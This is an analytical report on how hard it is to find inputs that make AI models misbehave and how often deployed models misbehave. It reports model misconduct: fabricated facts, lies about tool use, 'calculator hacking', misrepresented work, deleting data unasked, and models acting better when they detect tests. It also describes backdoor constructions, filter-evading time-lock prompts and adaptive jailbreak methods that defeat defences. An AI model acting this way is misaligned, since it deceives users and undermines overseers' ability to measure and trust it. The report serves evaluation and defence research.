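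The closest result for text assumes that each position in the input is random and independent of the others. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that an attacker can then efficiently find errors by changing a number of positions that grows more slowly than the input's length. The words of a sentence depend heavily on each other, so this proof doesn't cover ordinary language.

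### Inputs that exist but resist search

A triggering input is much less dangerous if no attacker can find it. Garg and colleagues show that cryptography can hide such inputs. Their classifier accepts an input only if it comes with a valid digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. Some altered inputs with valid signatures would still fool the classifier. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every signature, but one with realistic computing power could not, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

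Garg and colleagues designed the learning task to make this work, so their result is not evidence that ordinary models have such protection. A company could apply the idea by making an AI agent follow only signed instructions, but the agent would still read unsigned web pages and emails, which could influence it.

Training may be unable to find a model without bad inputs even if one exists. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs another artificial classification task. The task has a maximally robust solution, but the paper proves under a standard cryptographic assumption that learning it is computationally hard.

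A malicious trainer can use the same cryptography to hide triggering inputs from testers. In one construction from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the trainer adds a routine that checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the routine determines the output. Assuming one-way functions exist, no efficient tester without the secret signing key can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A tester who reads the classifier's code may still notice the routine.

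The paper's other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random features and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. This backdoor is easier for others to use than the signature-based one, because anyone who sees a single altered input next to its original can work out the key and use it on other inputs. Seeing signed examples doesn't help anyone make a new signature.

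Suppose someone invents a training method that leaves no input with a harmful neighbour. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier will pass every efficient test that an honest one passes, even though every input has a harmful neighbour. A buyer would need proof that the trainer followed the method and generated its random numbers honestly. The paper also suggests averaging the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input, a partial remedy that doesn't require finding the backdoor. This works only if the noise is large compared with the change that activates the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

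It is uncertain how far the proofs apply to current language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the one-layer proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which pre-trained models don't have, and that the extension to language models relies on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is closer to real systems because it covers deep networks, and its form of undetectability holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power.

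Backdoors that come from poisoned training data are easier to recover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. If training on those labels teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the trigger too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could not install triggers that were too hard for the defender to learn. The defender needs full access to the model. They also need examples of the trigger, which may not be available before the first attack. The result doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

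Inputs can also be easy for an attacker to make but hard for a filter to recognise. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this can happen, using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The attacker hides a harmful instruction behind such a puzzle in the prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from ordinary ones.

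The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that there are many different innocent prompts, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It also uses a model built to decode these prompts. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter slower than the model can fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, but the theorem shows only that such filters fail for some models. They argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum that stole over $60 million through a flaw that had seemed artificial.

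Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters has a similar limit. It shows that there is a model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the model's harmful outputs from safe ones. They accept that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem matters less for plain bomb-making instructions than for something like a long business plan whose harm appears only when someone carries it out.

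Even a developer who trusts the training process has to search for triggering inputs. A model may behave well in every test but badly in some related situation, for example when its input shows that testing is over. Running the model on a suspected input is an easy check, but finding that input is much harder. Wu and Hilton's hash-function model shows that no efficient search can work for every model if the hash is secure. Access to the weights may help with ordinary models. For instance, researchers could find an internal pattern linked to bad behaviour and then optimise a text to activate it.

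Such a search can still fail if the model misbehaves only in a situation that it can recognise but nobody can yet create. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but no known method can find them with today's computers. The search may also return jailbreaks, which show that an attacker can make the model misbehave, but not that it would do so without an attacker. To rule out jailbreaks, researchers would need to define which inputs could arise without an attacker, and it is hard to write a definition that excludes every jailbreak but keeps the rare situations they are looking for.

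## How hard is it to find triggering inputs in current models?

Professional testers still find triggering inputs in most of the leading models they examine, but finding them in the best-defended models takes far longer than it used to. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later, and some recent searches have found nothing. The strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on who searched, what methods they used and how long they spent.

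### How a search becomes a number

Testers choose harmful goals, such as getting instructions for a chemical weapon or making an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a web browser) leak private data. They then try to reach each goal within a budget of attempts, hours or money, and a grader decides which responses count as successes. If the grader is right, the worst case is at least as bad as what the testers found.

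Some testers report the attack success rate after a stated number of attempts, and others report the time or money they spent before the first success. Many look for a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable strategy that works on most of the harmful requests in a field. This is much harder to find than a single triggering input, so a model may answer several dangerous questions and still have no known universal jailbreak.

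A single success proves that a triggering input exists only if the testers can repeat it. An input that worked once might have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and have worked by luck. OpenAI's public bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting safety problems, addresses this by requiring anyone who reports a way to hijack an agent to show that it works at least half of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Such a report establishes a triggering input at a threshold of one half.

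*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on two Anthropic models. Every apparent success was judged a second time, because a grader's rare false alarms add up over that many attempts.

Measured success rates depend heavily on which attacks are counted. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers also ran a subset of the competition's attacks against the models and counted how many of the forbidden behaviours these attacks could produce. One query was enough for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models. These figures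 are much higher because they describe an attacker who starts with a collection of other people's attacks, while the 3.4% includes every poor attempt that anyone made.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a 2026 competition with 13 models in which participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. People rarely submit an attack that has obviously failed, so the success rate per submission would be higher than the rate per attempt.

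### Why the number of attempts matters

The formula for aggregate risk also applies to repeated attempts at one goal. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore fails against most people willing to try 100 times.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some goals are harder than others. Suppose that half of the goals have p = 2% and the other half are impossible. The average success rate for one attempt is still 1%, but the rate after many attempts is lower:

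| Attempts per goal | All goals at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The two sets of goals look identical after one attempt and almost identical after ten. Only a long test shows that half of the goals are safe from this attacker.

Published figures suggest that differences of this kind are common. VentureBeat lists an attack success rate against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after 100. If both figures come from the same test, some goals were probably much harder than others, because 100 independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have reached 99%. Hughes and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that success kept rising over thousands of attempts.

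An attacker who reads each refusal can improve the next attempt, so the hundredth may have a much better chance than the first. But near-copies of a failed attempt tend to fail too, and a company may ban the account before the attacker gets to 100. Testers therefore have to measure the success rate after 100 attempts, because nobody can reliably calculate it from the rate after one.

The choice of attacks can matter even more than the number of attempts. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's figure of about 50% success after ten attempts for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 in a test by the security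 firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence of progress on the Gray Swan test. But the 50% figure comes from a different test, and some attacks are much better suited to a particular model than others, so the gap between 50% and 2.0% is not good evidence of progress.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

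A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence works against attackers who don't know about it. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and keeps changing the attack to try to get past it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent, while the non-adaptive attacker uses the same web pages against every defence.

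*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to a defence. Two of the defences it covers are meant to protect agents from prompt injection through the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. An automated search adapted to each defence succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Human testers also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

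Other published defences did little better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises results showing attack success rates above 90% against twelve defences and above 50% against another eight. It adds that a detector that scores ten percent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. Uesato and colleagues found the same problem in 2018 when they re-tested image classifiers.

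These results probably overstate how easily an outsider could break a commercial product. *Beyond Pattern Matching* attributes them to attackers who can see the model's internal gradients or work out a detector's decision boundary, and it concludes only that such attackers can defeat any defence that relies on a single mechanism. Products usually combine several. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day public contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or roughly 70 people, solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

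### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on a layered defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two models to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checks each request, and the other reads the response as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

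To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report for a single strategy that would make the prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

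The testers got forbidden answers but found no universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in over 30, so a test made up of questions like the easiest one would have made the same system look much weaker.

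The best reports mainly exploited the grader. Some got high scores because they elicited very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected points, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but its author had benefited from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the output. Anthropic didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers, though it would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

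Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training and 14% for one with ordinary safety training. It fell to 2% when they added the input classifier and to 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% rate is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing, probably because the testers had altered their questions so much that the answers often missed the original point. The classifiers provided most of the protection in this test, and safety training provided very little.

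The prototype, which had survived thousands of hours of attacks by bounty hunters, was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, covering only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, but no bounty hunters attacked it.

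Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed most of this gap. They had testers attack four systems, with eight target questions each. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five questions at least half as well as an unprotected model, and as a universal jailbreak if it got answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the test | Share of traffic refused |
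|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, which also uses the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the earlier design took an average of 27 hours to find. The one against the second system took 100 hours. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

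The counts are too small to rank the newer systems, although Cunningham and colleagues call the last row their strongest result. If the final system were as easy to break as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one high-risk vulnerability about 48% of the time, assuming vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate. Even at the earlier design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives better evidence of an improvement over the earlier design. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design, although the bounty rules and some of the questions changed between tests.

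The table lists zero universal jailbreaks for the third system because the bounty hunters found none in 569,000 attempts. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What the defences cost ordinary users

A defence can stop more attacks by refusing more requests, so its success rate means little without its refusal rate. The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This figure includes justified refusals, so the share of wrongly refused requests must be smaller. On a service with a billion queries a day, 0.05% would still be 500,000 refusals.

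These refusals are probably not spread evenly across topics. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers affected harmless chemistry questions more than other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that the component that reads the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an external classifier did. A chemistry teacher could therefore get refusals at a much higher rate than the average.

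Comparable figures are rare for other defences. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also claims that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, but its safety overview gives no figures for this. If the jailbreaks in the set are mostly ones that worked on earlier models, the 91.5% is better evidence of how Astra handles old attacks than of whether attackers could find new ones.

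### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has compared the effort needed to break different systems. Its expert attackers look for universal jailbreaks that extract answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found such jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

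The report's best-known comparison is between two models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first model. The second model required a new jailbreak, which took the institute over seven hours to develop, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

However, biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, so this comparison shows progress where companies have worked hardest. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute (2025) contrasts the five hours needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse with the ten minutes needed for other harmful content.

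More capable models are not automatically harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A company's work on its defences seems to matter much more.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that the institute's testers then took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

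For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models, using a toolkit it built from publicly known techniques. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with this toolkit would cost over $14,000.

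Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations of techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 expert-guided combinations produced 385. The dollar figures are based on a low-effort attacker, so a skilled one might pay less. FAR.AI's announcement also includes no refusal rates for harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would top such a ranking.

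### When one search fails and another succeeds

When its searches find nothing, FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety", and GPT-5.6 shows why. According to OpenAI's system card, as reported by the security company Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards. But the institute expected further testing to find similar attacks, and FAR.AI deliberately tried only a representative set of known techniques.

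A search for universal jailbreaks can also miss narrower ones. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to one kind of cyber request. Counting jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks that bypass cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

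If skilled people with a good method and a large budget search for triggering inputs and find none, less skilled people using the same method will probably find none either. But the failed search can't show that no triggering input exists.

### How much does extra effort protect?

If an attack takes seven hours of expert work, most casual users will not manage it, and the company has more chances to notice it. On a live service, someone who makes thousands of suspicious requests may lose their account long before they succeed. Bounty hunters often have an easier time than real attackers. Sharma and colleagues told theirs how the defence worked and which answers had passed, information a real attacker would not normally have.

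But a few days of work is a small obstacle for a determined group, and only one person has to do it. Like Model B's secret string, a published universal jailbreak works for everyone until the company blocks it, so the time needed to find another after each fix matters more than the time needed to find the first. Companies are trying to find these attacks before others do by automating the search. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, which learned to resist it. OpenAI says this made GPT-5.6 its most robust release at the time, yet the institute still broke it in every round before launch.

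An attacker can also switch to another model, so a $14,000 search on one model offers little protection if a $58 search on another gives equally useful help. Models with downloadable weights are even easier to attack, taking about 15 times less effort by Davies's estimate. Their users can switch off external filters and cheaply remove the refusal training, and the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded.

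## How often do models misbehave in ordinary use?

At most about 1.4% of the ChatGPT responses that OpenAI checked in March 2026 showed any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour it was tracking. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 over two weeks and had another model grade the last response in each. The most common problem, at 322.3 per 100,000 responses, was that the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. Disallowed sexual content appeared 110.2 times per 100,000, help with violent wrongdoing 15.9 times and unsafe help with self-harm 3.7 times. The 1.4% is the sum of all 20 rates, and it is an upper limit because one response can fall into several categories.

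Williams and colleagues excluded several groups of users and products from these rates, but they did not exclude people who were trying to get forbidden content. Those people probably account for some of the failures, so the rate for everyone else may be lower.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation estimates how often a model will misbehave before it is released, and so before users encounter the failures. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model. The unreleased model then writes a new reply to each message, given the conversation up to that point. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers then freeze the grader's instructions for each category, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, they run the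 same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

The replay covers only one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect, so GPT-5.4 is the real test. They registered a first set of forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing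 their method with, and correcting these made the method compare less favourably.

### How good were the forecasts?

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresented work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
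| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lies about tools, such as invented search results, more than tripled between the two models, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search. That forecast was 21 times too low and implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate, when the rate had actually tripled. Across all the models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

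The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are a hundred times more common than others, so any method that can tell the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which were available without any simulation.

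A developer may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, across nine categories of disallowed content and three releases. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%).

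Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without those three cases, simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7 out of 10. Simulation still looks better, but the difference is small given so few cases. When small changes are included, simulation scores 20 out of 27 and the difficult prompts score 16.

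The difficult prompts are a much worse measure of how common a failure is. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the difficult prompts about violence, more than a thousand times its rate in real traffic. It failed on none of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, such as fraud, but in real traffic it helped users with such wrongdoing in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

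Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from the difficult prompts by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. Simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories, though a line through three points is a weak baseline. The statistical test gave p = 0.047, but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before release, the test gave p = 0.13.

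Simulation had more trouble beating a forecast that failure rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The registered test scores each forecast by the probability it assigned to the number of failures that later occurred. On this test, simulation did better than the unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The average depends heavily on a few common categories. Simulation would have been ahead if fabricated facts were left out, and much further behind without lies about tools.

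Williams and colleagues point out that simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly by construction, since the old rate is always wrong by at least 1.5 times in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much. Still, a developer that assumes nothing will change can never get an early warning, and simulation did give one for lies about tools.

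### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start sending different messages. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own past conversations. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates came mostly from the simulation. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which showed the effect of the change in messages.

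The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, forecasts for later models should not have errors that large. The two kinds of error can cancel out, so some of the good forecasts may be partly due to luck.

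In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the system prompt during these periods, so changes in traffic may not explain all of the variation. A rate measured in one fortnight may not hold in the next. Using the most recent conversations might help, but Williams and colleagues drew theirs from a longer period.

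The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success, in a retrospective test where it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. That result applies only to behaviours that occur more than about three times per 100,000 responses, and only if the audit always catches a new behaviour with ten examples in the sample.

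### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes the measured failure rate too low. OpenAI reports that this has affected the results of some alignment tests. Replayed conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, because real users wrote them.

Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, a separate copy of the model classified each conversation by whether it came from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

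The other two checks used monitors that read the model's written reasoning. One looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment and found them in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in conventional alignment tests. The other looked for any reasoning about how the model would be graded or overseen and found it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. On all three checks, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

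The first check shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked to. Many of the conventional tests were easy to spot because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file called solution.py. The other two checks count only the suspicions the model writes down. Transformer, a news site, points out that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so it may recognise tests more often than the measured rate suggests.

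Newer models may also recognise replayed work more often. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with two models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Astra misbehaved seriously about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness. This makes the comparison more believable, but awareness that didn't appear in the written reasoning could still have affected the results.

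The problem is greater in staged tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found written awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* says that some of the alignment training used on OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its awareness of being tested. If so, training can lower a measured failure rate while making the measurement less trustworthy.

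However, according to one reply in a forum discussion started by Williams and colleagues, models also mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. Both also happen in real use, so suspicion doesn't always come from an artificial test.

### Replaying work that uses tools

A session in which an AI agent edits files and searches company systems is much harder to replay than a chat. The agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the files may have changed since the original session. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that researchers are trying to forecast.

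Williams and colleagues therefore had another model write the tools' responses. They tested this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. To check realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions also gave failure rates close to the real ones.

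These results are encouraging, but they mostly test how realistic the simulation is. A model that fools GPT-5.4 also may not fool a more capable model. In the later test with Astra, the simulated version won 42.6% of the time against a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI graded the misbehaviour in that test by severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Flags at levels 1 and 2, which include overstating confidence, occurred in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra therefore misbehaved in about one task in seven if all levels count, or one in 1,600 if only level 3 and above count. The tasks came only from OpenAI employees, and OpenAI warns that the results do not directly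 measure safety for outside customers.

### Can outsiders do the same test?

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. Outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users shared these chats in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of the conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

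*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is twice as bad as the last. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although nobody had seen the behaviour when its conversations took place.

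The forecast errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than for the others. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the conversations in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in misalignment forecasts only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a grader can hardly detect unstated doubts without seeing the reasoning.

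Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, which would make the agreement weak evidence about high-stakes behaviour. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

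### When false alarms outnumber real failures

All of these rates count what a grader flags, and a grader makes mistakes. If the true rate is r, the grader detects a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good responses, then

flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose a grader detects 90% of real failures and wrongly flags only 0.01% of good responses. That would be excellent for most purposes, but the table shows that its flags become less reliable as failures become rarer.

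| Real failures per 100,000 | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.9% |

If the real failure rate is 1 per 100,000, the measured rate is about 10.9 per 100,000, almost eleven times as high. If a developer then makes the failure ten times rarer, the measured rate falls only to about 10.1, so the improvement is barely visible.

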